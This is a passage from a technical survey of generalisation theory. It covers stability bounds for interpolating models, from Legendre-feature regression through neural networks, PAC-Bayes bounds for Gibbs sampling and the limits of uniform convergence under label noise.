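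These figures are heuristic, because Legendre features break the assumptions of the benign overfitting theorem. The first feature is the constant 1, so its mean isn't zero. All the features are functions of one number x, so they are far from independent. Their tails are also too heavy. Near the ends of the interval, the rescaled feature √(2k + 1)·P_k(x) can be as large as √(2k + 1), and its chance of exceeding t falls only like 1/t⁴ up to that size, much more slowly than for a sub-Gaussian feature. Close to the interpolation threshold, the Runge phenomenon makes the true error much larger than any Gaussian formula predicts.

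The dependence between features has one consequence that no choice of basis can avoid. Suppose that the inputs are random and the labels noisy.

1. Among n uniform inputs, some pair lies within a small distance δ with probability of about n²δ/2.
2. A polynomial that fits both labels has to change by about σ over that distance, so its slope reaches about σ/δ. At a fixed degree, this forces the squared parameters, and with them the excess risk, to be at least of order σ²/δ².
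3. Averaging 1/δ² over small δ gives an infinite integral.

The expected excess risk is therefore infinite at every finite degree d ≥ n − 1 for any method that fits the data exactly. By the replace-one identity, on-average stability is infinite too. Both are infinite because of the few datasets in which two inputs nearly coincide. With n = 20, about 2% of datasets have two inputs within 0.0001 of each other, so the estimates above describe typical datasets, not the average. Gradient descent for a fixed number of steps avoids the infinite average because it doesn't run long enough to fit such a pair.

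### The stability bound at convergence

If gradient descent runs until the slowest-shrinking component of the residual is a fraction s of its starting size, the stability bound is L²·ln(1/s)/μ_min. Here μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and L² is 4r² times the largest possible ‖φ(x)‖², where r is the largest residual.

At x = ±1 every polynomial has size 1, so the largest ‖φ(x)‖² is d + 1. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average one, which is the average of ‖φ(x_i)‖² over the training inputs. For uniform inputs this is about Σ_k 1/(2k + 1), or ½·ln d + 1. The bound is therefore typically at least about

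4r²·(d + 1)·ln(1/s)/(½·ln d + 1).

For d = 1,000, r = 1 and s = 0.01, the bound is about 4,200, although the labels are of order 1. Replacing the largest squared length in L² with the average reduces this to 4·ln(100), or about 18. The smaller value isn't a valid bound, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover x = ±1, but it shows how much of the looseness comes from the ends of the interval. Neither value depends on n, so more data doesn't help.

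The table compares the bound with the Gaussian estimate of the population risk, for n = 20, f(x) = x, σ² = 0.09 and the standard basis. The training risk is zero, so the population risk equals the generalisation gap. Always predicting 0 gives a risk of 0.42.

| Degree | Estimated population risk | Stability bound, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 4,200 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 270,000 |
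| 10⁹ | 0.22 | 1.6 billion |

The second descent ends by degree 200, after which the estimated risk rises slowly as the fit loses signal. Multiplying the degree by five million raises the risk by about half, but it raises the bound by a factor of more than a million because the bound is nearly proportional to d.

The factor d + 1 comes from very few inputs. At degree 1,000, ‖φ(x)‖² is 1,001 at the two end points, about 3.0 at x = 0 and 4.4 on average. It exceeds 100 only within about 0.00015 of an end point, and about one in 6,500 uniformly drawn inputs falls that close. A test set of ordinary size would contain few such inputs, if any.

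Unlike in the earlier regressions, early stopping doesn't keep the stability bound small here. Gradient descent learns the weight on P_k at a rate of 2λ_k per unit of ηT, so it needs ηT of about 1.5 to learn 63% of the straight line P_1. At that point the bound 2L²ηT/n is 12r²(d + 1)/n. When the model is overparameterised, d + 1 is greater than n, so the bound exceeds 12r² and is vacuous before the model has learned a straight line, let alone any noise. With a fixed degree, the same expression goes to zero as the number of examples grows, so the bound does work in the classical regime, where there are many more examples than parameters.

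### Different bases, different bounds

The choice of basis affects both the fit and the bound, but not in the same direction. The table gives the quantities used in the bound for d = 1,000, r = 1 and s = 0.01.

| Basis | Largest ‖φ(x)‖² | Average ‖φ(x)‖² | Bound, at least | Interpolant as d grows, n fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre, standard | 1,001 | 4.4 | 4,200 | Conjecture: shrinks to zero like 1/ln d |
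| Legendre, orthonormal | 1,002,001 | 1,001 | 18,000 | Shrinks to zero |
| Chebyshev | 1,001 | 501 | 37 | Shrinks to zero |
| Powers 1, x, x², … | 1,001 | 4.4 | 4,200 | Depends on the target |

The Chebyshev polynomials satisfy T_k(cos θ) = cos kθ, so their size hardly varies across the interval, and the largest squared length of the feature vector is only about twice the average. For well-separated inputs away from the ends, K is close to 500 times the identity, and the bound is close to its lower limit of about 37. By this measure, Chebyshev regression is more than a hundred times as stable as standard Legendre regression. Yet at this degree the Chebyshev interpolant is close to zero away from the training points, while the standard Legendre interpolant still follows the target. The orthonormal Legendre interpolant also tends to zero away from the training points, but its bound is about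 500 times the Chebyshev bound.

A small stability bound can accompany poor predictions, since a model that ignores its data is perfectly stable. The problem here is that the bound is large in both Legendre bases, even though the fit keeps most of a simple signal in one and almost none in the other.

Conversely, the powers of x give very different fits from the standard Legendre basis but the same lower estimate of 4,200. E[x^(2k)] is 1/(2k + 1), the same as E[P_k(x)²], and both x^k and P_k have size 1 at the ends, so the largest and average squared lengths are the same for both bases. High powers of x resemble each other closely on [−1, 1], so the smallest eigenvalue of K for this basis is far below the average and the actual bound is much larger than 4,200.

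Wein and Wojtowytsch explain when fitting with powers of x works. With infinitely many powers, the minimum-norm solution is a power series whose coefficients have a finite sum of squares, and such a series converges wherever |x| < 1. The function e^(3x−3) has such a series, and a degree-1,000 fit to 15 points was extremely accurate. The series for 1/(1 + 25x²) diverges once |x| exceeds 1/5, and fits to this function oscillated heavily near the ends of the interval. This happened even at Chebyshev points, which are denser near the ends. The lowest-degree interpolant at those points converges to the function as n grows, so the extra parameters made the fit worse.

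They prove a stronger guarantee when the solution instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the target's power series has only non-negative coefficients and the inputs include 0 and 1 and are spread evenly over [0, 1], the fit stays close to the target between the data points at any sufficiently high degree. If the target also has a finite m-th derivative at 1, the largest error is at most of order n^(−m). The result covers a narrow class of functions, and its proof uses the shape of the fitted polynomial, not stability. The same kind of fit to sin(3x)/(3x), whose power series coefficients alternate in sign, oscillated strongly at the ends of the interval.

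### Related stability calculations

There seems to be no published stability calculation for regression on Legendre features. Two general results come close to covering this case, but the large norms of the feature vectors at the ends of the interval cause problems for both.

Rangamani and colleagues bound the leave-one-out stability of minimum-norm kernel regression. In the 2020 version, the first step limits the rise in loss when one example is left out by

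(2M + κ(‖w‖ + ‖w_{−i}‖))·κ‖w − w_{−i}‖,

where M is the largest label and κ the largest value of the kernel ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. In the two-point example κ is 3, and the expression averages 4.7 over the two points, against a true average rise of 0.51. For a small problem this is tolerable. But κ equals d + 1 for Legendre features. The final theorem places κ in constants that it describes as independent of the dimension, and for this basis they grow with the degree. At d = 1,000 the factor κ² alone is about a million.

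The stability theorem that Xu and colleagues use for comparison requires feature vectors of length at most 1. Legendre features meet this condition after division by √(d + 1), which multiplies the squared length of the true parameter vector by d + 1. For the target f(x) = x, the term ‖w*‖²/(ηT) then stays above 1 until ηT reaches d + 1. By then, the term that grows with training is at least (d + 1)V²/n, up to constants, where V is the limit on the size of the noise. With V = 0.3, n = 20 and d = 1,000, this is 4.5, so the bound is vacuous throughout training.

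Their experiments include a similar example with 1,000 independent Gaussian features whose eigenvalues are 1/i. This keeps the Legendre spectrum, up to a factor of about 2, but removes the dependence between features and the long feature vectors at the ends of the interval. The excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator was 5 times the lowest excess risk during training for n = 50, 10 times for n = 100 and 24 times for n = 200. The heuristic predicts the direction of this trend, because noise adds more as d/n falls, but it doesn't predict the pace. The interpolator's excess risk roughly doubled each time n doubled, while 1/ln(d/n) rose by only about 30 to 40%.

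## Stability bounds that stay informative under interpolation

Hardt and colleagues' bound, which was vacuous for Legendre regression, treats the gradient length L as a constant, although gradients shrink as a model fits its data. Since 2020, researchers have proved bounds that replace L with a quantity that shrinks with the training risk. Some of these bounds stay informative for models that interpolate clean labels, but when labels are noisy, they are informative only if the model does not fit the noise.

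### Small losses have small gradients

Let g(w) be the loss on one example. If g is never negative and β-smooth, then ‖∇g(w)‖² ≤ 2βg(w), for the following reason:

1. Smoothness keeps g below a parabola: g(u) ≤ g(w) + ∇g(w)·(u − w) + (β/2)‖u − w‖² for every u.
2. At u = w − ∇g(w)/β, the right-hand side is g(w) − ‖∇g(w)‖²/(2β).
3. Since g(u) is at least zero, this expression is too.

For the squared loss on one example, β is 2‖φ(x)‖² and the two sides are equal, so the inequality loses nothing.

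Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this inequality to bound an on-average version of parameter stability for convex losses. They average the distance between the parameters learned from S and from S⁽ⁱ⁾ over the datasets, the position i and the algorithm's random choices. A step on the replaced example adds at most η times the lengths of two gradients, and each length is at most √(2β × loss). The average distance after T steps is therefore at most

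(2√(2β)/n) Σ_t η_t E√R̂(w_t).

This is the earlier convex bound with √(2βR̂(w_t)) in place of L.

They also relate the gap to D², the average squared distance between the two parameter vectors. For any c > 0,

expected gap ≤ (β/c)·E R̂(A(S)) + ((β + c)/2)·D².

If the training risk is zero, c can go to zero, which leaves βD²/2. No Lipschitz constant or supremum over datasets remains.

Suppose now that the best achievable risk is zero, so that some w* fits every possible example exactly. A rate of 1/n follows in three steps:

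1. With a constant step size η ≤ 1/(2β), each step reduces ‖w_t − w*‖² by at least η times the loss on the example it uses. Starting from zero, the expected training risks along the whole run add up to at most ‖w*‖²/η, however long the run is.
2. Lei and Ying's bound on D² is 8eβ(1 + T/n)/n times the sum of η²·E R̂(w_t). With step 1, this is at most 8eβη(1 + T/n)‖w*‖²/n.
3. For T = n and η = 1/(2β), D² is at most about 22‖w*‖²/n, and the training risk of the averaged parameters is at most 2β‖w*‖²/n. The gap inequality with c = β then limits the population risk to about 26β‖w*‖²/n.

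A bound with a fixed L gives a rate of 1/√n at best, even when the best risk is zero. When the best risk is positive, Lei and Ying also obtain a rate of 1/√n for the excess risk, using about n steps of size proportional to 1/√n.

The 1/n rate doesn't guarantee a useful bound. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1, so that β = 2 and the bound is 52‖w*‖²/n. If their variance is spread equally over p > n directions, a model that always predicts 0 has a risk of ‖w*‖²/p, which is less than 1/52 of the bound. The bound is informative only when w* has moderate length and its signal lies in directions where the features have high variance. In standard Legendre regression, the bound is uninformative for a different reason, which is that β = 2(d + 1) grows with the degree d. For the target f(x) = x, the bound is 52(d + 1)/n, which exceeds 52 in the overparameterised case, where d + 1 > n. Always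 predicting 0 has a risk of only 0.33.

Long training also loosens the bound on D², because the factor 1 + T/n makes it about 50 times larger after 100 passes than after one. Lei and Ying also give a stability bound for least-squares regression that does not grow with training time. Its long-run value, multiplied by L, is of order L²/μ_min, which is again vacuous for p ≥ n.

The total training risk of a run to interpolation is of order ‖ŵ‖²/η, where ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator. Label noise makes this total much larger. It adds at least 2σ²n/β to the expected ‖ŵ‖², because the kernel matrix has n eigenvalues whose average is at most β/2. The bound on the gap divides the total by n, so it stays above a fixed multiple of σ² however much data there is.

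### Classification with a margin

The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = yφ(x)ᵀw and the label y is ±1. If ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ 1, the length of its gradient is at most the loss itself, which shrinks faster than the square root of the loss as the loss approaches zero. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, used this to show that very long training does not harm stability when the data are separable with margin γ, meaning that some unit vector v satisfies yφ(x)ᵀv ≥ γ for every example.

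1. Removing one example and retraining changes the parameters, on average over the examples, by at most (η/n) Σ_t R̂(w_t).
2. The vector v·ln(T)/γ has a loss of at most 1/T on every example. Gradient descent competes with this vector, so its training risks add up to at most about 2ln²T/(ηγ²).
3. The loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the gap is at most twice the distance in step 1. For η = ½, the population risk is at most about 4ln²T/(γ²T) + 4ln²T/(γ²n).

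With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.27 after 10,000 steps and 0.54 after 100 million. Both values are informative because they are below ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the logistic loss of a model with all parameters at zero. By comparison, the bound 2L²ηT/n grows from 1 to 10,000 over the same range of steps. The first bound is much looser when the margin is small. With γ = 0.1 and T = n, it is 6.8 at n = 10,000 and doesn't fall below 0.69 until n is about 170,000.

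Clean labels help because a single parameter vector fits the whole distribution, so its norm need not grow with n, and an example that the model already fits hardly moves the parameters. With noisy labels, an overparameterised model can still separate the training data, but the margin γ shrinks. If the inputs are n orthogonal vectors of length 1, any labels are separable, and the best margin is exactly 1/√n. Then γ²n = 1, and the bound is above 300 at n = T = 10,000. More generally, if a share q of the labels is wrong and the model fits each wrong label along its own direction, 1/γ² is at least of order qn, so the bound again does not shrink with n.

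Unlike uniform stability, this bound can take different values for true and random labels. The squared loss lacks the property this bound relies on, because its ratio of gradient to loss, 2‖φ(x)‖/|residual|, grows without limit as the model approaches an exact fit. The bound also depends on how quickly a classification loss falls. For a loss that falls like u^(−α), the term that grows with training is of order T^(2/(2+α))/n, and the bound is best at T = n. Schliserman and Koren conclude that exponential tails strike a good balance, because slower tails delay the fit and faster ones weaken the stability bound.

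### Networks with one hidden layer

A neural network's training loss is not convex in its parameters, so a step on a shared example can push two training runs apart. This effect is small for a very wide network near its starting point. Suppose the network has m hidden units, each unit's output is multiplied by ±1/√m, and training changes only the first layer. The most negative curvature of the training risk is then of order 1/√m, so extra width makes the problem closer to convex. Earlier analyses of such networks mostly worked in the kernel regime, where the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial parameters. The kernel of that linear model is the neural tangent kernel.

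Richards and Kuzborskij avoid the linear approximation. For regression with a smooth activation function, they require a width of order (ηT)⁵ and bound the gap by a constant times

(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n) · E min_W {R̂(W) + C‖W − W_0‖²/(ηT)},

where W_0 is the initial weight matrix and C a constant. With clean labels, one can choose an interpolating W close to W_0, and the bound becomes of order ‖W − W_0‖²/n for ηT up to n. With noisy labels and ηT = n^a, the population risk is at most

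(1 + C/n^(1−a))(σ² + C′‖W* − W_0‖²/n^a),

where W* is the best network of that width and C and C′ are constants. For a = ½, this implies an excess risk of order 1/√n if W* stays near W_0. At a = 1, the factor in front of σ² no longer tends to 1, so the bound cannot show that the excess risk vanishes. The required width is also enormous. With n = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, it is 10¹⁰ for a = ½ and 10²⁰ for a = 1.

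For classification, *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023) greatly reduces the required width. It shows that, with losses such as the logistic loss, the most negative curvature is at most a constant times R̂(w)/√m in magnitude, so the problem becomes more nearly convex as the network fits its data and the training risk falls.

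The central assumption is that some network at distance g(s) from the starting point has a training risk of s. If the width is at least of order g(1/T)⁴, the generalisation gap after T steps is at most of order g(1/T)²/n. When the data are separable in the neural tangent kernel's features with margin γ, g(s) is about ln(1/s)/γ. A width of order log⁴n and about n steps then give a test loss of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

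The polylogarithmic width requirement is still large in practice. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, the activation is the smooth function log(1 + e^u), n = T = 10,000, and the margin γ is 1, which is more than this network could have. The theorem's constants then give a required width of about 1.8 million hidden units and a bound of 0.20 on the gap. At γ = 0.5, the required width rises to about 29 million and the bound to 0.81, which is above ln 2.

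Neither analysis covers the ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero. Both proofs need to control the second derivative.

### Deep networks with the smallest weights

Parameter stability is an awkward measure for deep networks, because permuting or rescaling their units can change the parameters without changing any prediction. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore compare predictions. They consider the network with the smallest squared weights among all those that fit labels of ±1 exactly, and assume that an oracle finds it. Their theorem has three assumptions:

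- A network of the same width and no greater depth fits the data with a norm of at most B in every layer.
- Some layer k of the trained network is nearly rank one, so its output points in nearly the same direction for every input.
- The signal entering that layer, a single number for each input, is stable: with high probability, replacing one example changes it by at most ε.

The proof shows that the later layers preserve this stability. If layer k has rank exactly one, it passes on only one number. A ReLU network without bias terms scales with its input, so the layers after k can only multiply that number by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The smallest-weights condition keeps the number away from zero at every training example, since a tiny number would need large weights in later layers to reach ±1. Both networks fit the examples they share, which forces their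 constants to be close. With L layers, the change in the final prediction is at most (1 + 8B^(2L−k+1))ε.

For L = 5, k = 4 and B = 2, the factor is 1,025, so the theorem limits the change in prediction to 1 only if the signal is stable to within about a thousandth. The factor grows exponentially with depth. The theorem also assumes that the early layers are stable, which El Harzli and colleagues leave as an open question. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep Neural Networks*, reports experiments in which trained networks often consisted of a stable sub-network followed by several low-rank layers.

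The conclusion can fail without a low-rank layer. The counterexample is a three-layer network trained on two points, (½, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1. Replacing (½, 0) with (¼, 0) doubles the prediction at (½, 0) from 1 to 2, even though the selected signal, which depends only on the second coordinate, doesn't change. However, the predicted class stays the same, and the training set has only two examples.

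Label noise conflicts with the stability assumption. The proof compares two networks' predictions at the new example, where one network was trained on that example and the other was not. The first outputs the example's label exactly, so if the two predictions are close, the second must come close to the label without having seen it. It cannot do this when the example is mislabelled and the other data contradict its label.

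### Other ways of training

Stability proofs for non-convex losses usually need step sizes of order 1/t, which make training very slow. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for networks whose output grows by a factor a^H when all weights grow by a factor a. Only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class, and a step of size η_t acts like a step of size η_t‖w_t‖^(H−2) on the unit sphere. For the loss max(0, −y × output), the weights shrink during training, so for H = 3 steps of order 1/√t behave like steps of order 1/t.

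The resulting bound on the gap is of order T^κ/n for some κ below 1, and it allows several passes through the data. However, the weights shrink at the required rate only if the training loss stays above half of the lowest possible population loss, which Ma and colleagues assume to be positive. The bound therefore covers training on noisy labels but not models that fit them. Ma and colleagues point out that some such condition is necessary, because a training loss below that level forces a gap of at least half the lowest possible population loss. In their experiment, an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 trained faster and reached better accuracy with steps of order 1/√t than 1/t, which supports the choice of step size but does not test the bound.

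For convex smooth losses, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* extends Lei and Ying's method to momentum, which adds a fraction θ of the accumulated past gradients to each step. Momentum worsens the stability bound by a factor of order (1 − θ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for θ = 0.9 and 1,000 for θ = 0.99. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk is still of order 1/√n, with or without label noise. For a common schedule in which θ rises towards 1 during training, the stability bound grows polynomially with the number of steps, whereas an earlier bound grew exponentially.

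To find flat regions with low loss, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, study it under assumptions close to those of Taheri and Thrampoulidis and obtain a gap of order g(1/T)²/n + 1/T. The theorem requires ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²), which is 10⁻⁷ for η = 0.1 and T = 10,000. At that radius the method is almost the same as ordinary gradient descent, so the result does not explain any benefit of seeking flat regions. The version that uses one example per step needs a step size of order 1/T, so its step sizes sum to at most a constant, which is generally too little to train to interpolation.

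Sun and Lin also prove a bound without assuming interpolation. It compares training with a reference network w whose squared distance from the initialisation is at least 8ηT·R̂(w), and it includes that squared distance divided by n. If noise keeps R̂(w) above a positive constant, the bound grows like ηT/n, as the ordinary convex bound does.

*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) bounds the uniform stability of stochastic Gauss–Newton, which rescales each step using the curvature of the loss. The bound is tighter when the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix is large. The label-flipping argument applies to any uniform stability bound, so this one can be small only when the method does not fit arbitrary labels.

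### Gibbs sampling and bounds with numbers

The most informative numerical bounds come from outside stability theory. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) studies the Gibbs algorithm, which draws its parameters at random from a fixed prior distribution after reweighting each parameter vector w by e^(−bR̂(w)). The quantity b is called the inverse temperature, by analogy with physics. At b = 0 the draw does not depend on the data, and as b grows it concentrates on models that fit the training set.

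PAC-Bayes theory bounds the population error using the divergence between the final distribution and the prior. Maurer and colleagues express this divergence as an area. Plot the algorithm's average training risk against the inverse temperature, from 0 up to b. The divergence is the area between this curve and the horizontal line at its final height. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a sampled model has zero training risk, its population risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

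2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where A is the area under the curve. For n = 8,000, A = 400 and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.10.

Training risk can fall to nearly zero at large b with either true or random labels. With true labels it falls quickly as b increases, so the area under the curve is much smaller than with random labels, where the risk stays high up to much larger b. Several older bounds for the Gibbs algorithm depend on b/n instead of this curve, so they are the same for both kinds of labels and become vacuous when b exceeds n.

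The experiments use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise, to sample approximately from the Gibbs distribution. On 8,000 MNIST images divided into the digits 0–4 and 5–9, the training error with true labels was 0.17 at b = 500 and 0.1 at b = 1,000. With random labels, the error came down to about 0.1 only at b = 64,000, where the bound correctly stayed above 0.5. The bounds for true labels were close to the test error on MNIST, and Maurer and colleagues report non-trivial bounds on CIFAR-10 and SVHN too. On all ten MNIST classes with the full dataset, they obtained these values:

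| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound on population error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0118 | 0.0338 | 0.2470 |
| Convolutional | 0.0032 | 0.0182 | 0.2025 |

The bounds are 7 and 11 times the test error, but far below the 0.9 error of random guessing. Networks trained to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, also using a prior that does not depend on the data, had bounds of 0.32 to 0.55 for the fully connected architecture and 0.22 to 0.36 for the convolutional one.

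These values are not guarantees for the trained networks. A rigorous calculation must account for the difference between Langevin dynamics and exact Gibbs sampling, and the available theory would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷ even under favourable assumptions. For the two-class tasks, Maurer and colleagues instead multiply the area by a correction factor, chosen so that the bound for random labels just reaches its known error of ½. They assume the same factor also applies to true labels. With 8,000 examples the factor was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, so it made the bounds smaller. They justify the assumption only for a simplified linear model at very large b, though the bounds held in every experiment they tried.

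### What the results assume about noise

The next table shows how each result treats label noise and which quantity it bounds. When the lowest possible risk is zero, the excess risk equals the population risk.

| Result | Noisy labels | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and Ying | Allowed, with small steps and few passes | Gap and excess risk |
| Schliserman and Koren | Excluded | Population risk |
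| Richards and Kuzborskij | Allowed, with early stopping | Gap and excess risk |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Excluded for the 1/n rate | Gap and population risk |
| El Harzli and colleagues | Excluded in effect | Change in predictions |
| Ma and colleagues | Allowed if the network does not fit the noise | Gap |
| *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* | Allowed, with suitable steps | Excess risk |
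| Sun and Lin | Excluded for the 1/n rate | Gap and population risk |
| Maurer and colleagues | Allowed, including at interpolation | Population error |

Only Maurer and colleagues seem to have computed bounds for trained networks. The values given above for the stability results come from putting chosen numbers into those results' formulas.

The stability results cover either noisy labels or interpolation, but not both. They can still be informative despite this limitation. The margin γ and the distance g(s) depend on the data, so bounds based on them can distinguish a learnable task from random labels. The limitation also matters less for many image benchmarks, which have fairly clean labels, and the puzzle of interpolation arose partly from networks trained on these benchmarks.

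Even so, a fixed margin is a strong assumption. If g grows only logarithmically, the bound on the gap falls by about 62% as n rises from 15,000 to 50,000, allowing for the ln²n factor. In the experiments of Karp and colleagues, the gaps of residual networks fell by only 19% to 44% over that range. This suggests that, at these sample sizes, fitting real images takes the network further from its starting point as n grows. It does not refute the theory, because an upper bound need not follow the true gap.

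The regression with ten strong and a million weak directions is a direct test, because the model interpolates noisy labels and still predicts well. Replacing an example moves the parameters by about √2σ, so D² is about 2σ², and the typical squared feature length of 11 gives β = 22. Even with the exact distance, Lei and Ying's inequality bounds the gap by βD²/2 = 22σ², while the true gap is 1.011σ². Like the Lipschitz step, the inequality does not account for the direction in which the parameters move.

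## Limits that apply to every kind of generalisation bound

Most of the stability bounds above fail when a model fits noisy labels. Since 2019, several theorems have shown that this problem also affects other kinds of bound. Each theorem rules out bounds that use only certain information, such as the learned model or the training set, and together they narrow down what a successful bound has to use.

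### Uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training risk and population risk for every model in a class at once, so it holds for whichever of them the algorithm picks.

After the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to save uniform convergence bounds by shrinking the model class to the models that gradient descent reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, built examples in which this fails even for the smallest possible class. The simplest is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of f(x) = wᵀx. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n and n is the number of training examples. The noise part z has D independent Gaussian entries of variance 32/D and doesn't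 depend on the label. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one pass of gradient steps of size 1 over the data to increase y_i f(x_i). Each step adds y_i x_i to w, so the learned weights are 2nu on the signal part and Σ_i y_i z_i on the noise part.

The table gives the two contributions to y·f(x) for n = 1000 and D = 1,000,000. The prediction is right when their sum is positive.

| Inputs | From the signal | From the noise | Errors |
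|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | None |
| Fresh examples | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 0.004% |
| Training examples with the sign of every z_i reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | All |

The dataset in the last row is as likely as the original training set, because z and −z have the same distribution. The classifier has error 1 on this dataset but a population error of almost 0. A uniform convergence bound for any class that contains this classifier must be at least as large as that difference.

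Shrinking the class to the classifiers learned from typical datasets doesn't help. Any collection of datasets with probability above ½ must contain some dataset together with its sign-reversed partner, so the difference reappears. Removing more classifiers would exclude some that the algorithm outputs, so the bound would no longer apply to the algorithm (Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, 2021). Nagarajan and Kolter prove the same failure for a wide ReLU network and for an infinitely wide network with a frozen hidden layer. PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these settings too.

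Average-case stability has no trouble with this example. If we train without example i, y_i f(x_i) is about 4, give or take 1, so the classifier almost always gets the example right, and the leave-one-out error is about 0.004%. Stability compares models whose training sets share n − 1 examples, whereas the sign-reversed dataset changes every one of them. (Uniform stability is still 1, because its supremum includes examples whose noise part points against the learned weights.)

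Nagarajan and Kolter also measured published bounds on real networks. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell by about 63% while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds contain weight norms, which grew with n. The distance between networks trained on two independent datasets also grew, so measuring the norms from the centre of the region that training reaches would not help either. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The theorems leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with weight decay.

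Bartlett and Long object that the failure in the linear example is harmless, because the classifier predicts well in general and badly on one particular dataset. To guarantee good performance, one only needs to show that bad models rarely do well on their training data.

### Why noise demands the exact constant

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, studied this question for regression with noisy labels. Their model generalises the regression with ten strong and a million weak directions. A fixed number of Gaussian features have variance 1 and carry the signal. The rest are junk features whose variances add up to τ. The number of junk features goes to infinity first, then n does, with τ/n going to zero. The excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ then goes to zero, as the theory of benign overfitting predicts. They tried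 three ways of proving this by uniform convergence.

Limiting only the length of the parameter vector does not give a useful bound. The obvious class to use is the ball of all parameter vectors no longer than ŵ. The squared length of ŵ is about σ²n/τ, and the sample covariance of the features differs from the true one by an amount of order √(τ/n). The largest difference between training and population risk in the ball is of the order of the product of these two quantities, σ²√(n/τ), which goes to infinity.

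The second attempt uses only the interpolators that the algorithm outputs on typical datasets. In the simple case where the labels y are pure noise, training on the sign-reversed inputs −X with the same labels gives an interpolator w with Xw = −y. Its residuals on the original data are 2y_i, so its training risk there is 4σ², although its population risk is close to σ². The bound must cover this w, so it is at least 3σ², three times the true generalisation gap, and cannot guarantee an excess risk below 2σ². The result applies to many interpolation methods besides the minimum-norm one.

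Like the classification example, this argument concerns the absolute difference between the two risks. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro show that no similar argument can rule out one-sided bounds. Whenever an algorithm's excess risk goes to zero, a one-sided bound holds trivially over the models it learns from datasets on which it does well. But such a bound assumes what it is meant to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proofs control the absolute difference anyway.

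In the third attempt, the class contains only vectors that fit the current training set exactly and have length at most B. Such classes are often used in classical learning theory when zero training risk is expected. Known bounds for this class have the form c·B²ξ/n, where ξ is the largest squared length of a feature vector and c doesn't depend on the model. If τ grows with n, so that the junk features make up most of that length, B²ξ/n tends to σ² for B = ‖ŵ‖. Since the gap is at least σ², c then has to be exactly 1. The best general result available had c = 200,000·log³n, or about 66 million for n = 1000. Mikhail Belkin had said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds with tight enough constants and "no reason they should exist".

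Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proved a bound with the right constant for their setting. Among all interpolators of length at most α‖ŵ‖, the highest population risk tends to α²σ². A heuristic calculation gives the same value:

1. Every interpolator is ŵ + v with Xv = 0, and the squared lengths add. The limit on length therefore allows ‖v‖² to be at most (α² − 1)‖ŵ‖², or about (α² − 1)σ²n/τ.
2. To add much risk, v has to change the signal weights. A change of length s alters the n training predictions by a total squared amount of about s²n, which the junk weights must cancel. The junk features add about τ times the identity to the kernel matrix K, so cancelling takes a squared length of s²n/τ.
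3. Hence s² is at most about (α² − 1)σ². The signal features have variance 1, so the change adds s² to the risk, for a total of α²σ².

With α = 1 the excess risk vanishes, and an interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum has an excess risk of at most about 0.21σ². Allowing a slightly larger norm matters outside linear models, where training rarely finds the interpolator of exactly minimal norm. The proof relies on Gaussian features and on the limit of infinitely many junk features.

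They also derive a lower limit on the risk of any interpolator. With Gaussian features, even the best interpolator, chosen with knowledge of the true weights and the covariance Σ, has an expected risk of σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). For n = 1000 and p = 2010, this is an excess risk of 0.99σ². In the earlier table, the minimum-norm interpolator with 2,000 weak directions had an excess risk of 1.00σ², so almost all of its excess risk was unavoidable for a model that fits the noise.

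### Bounds computed from the learned model

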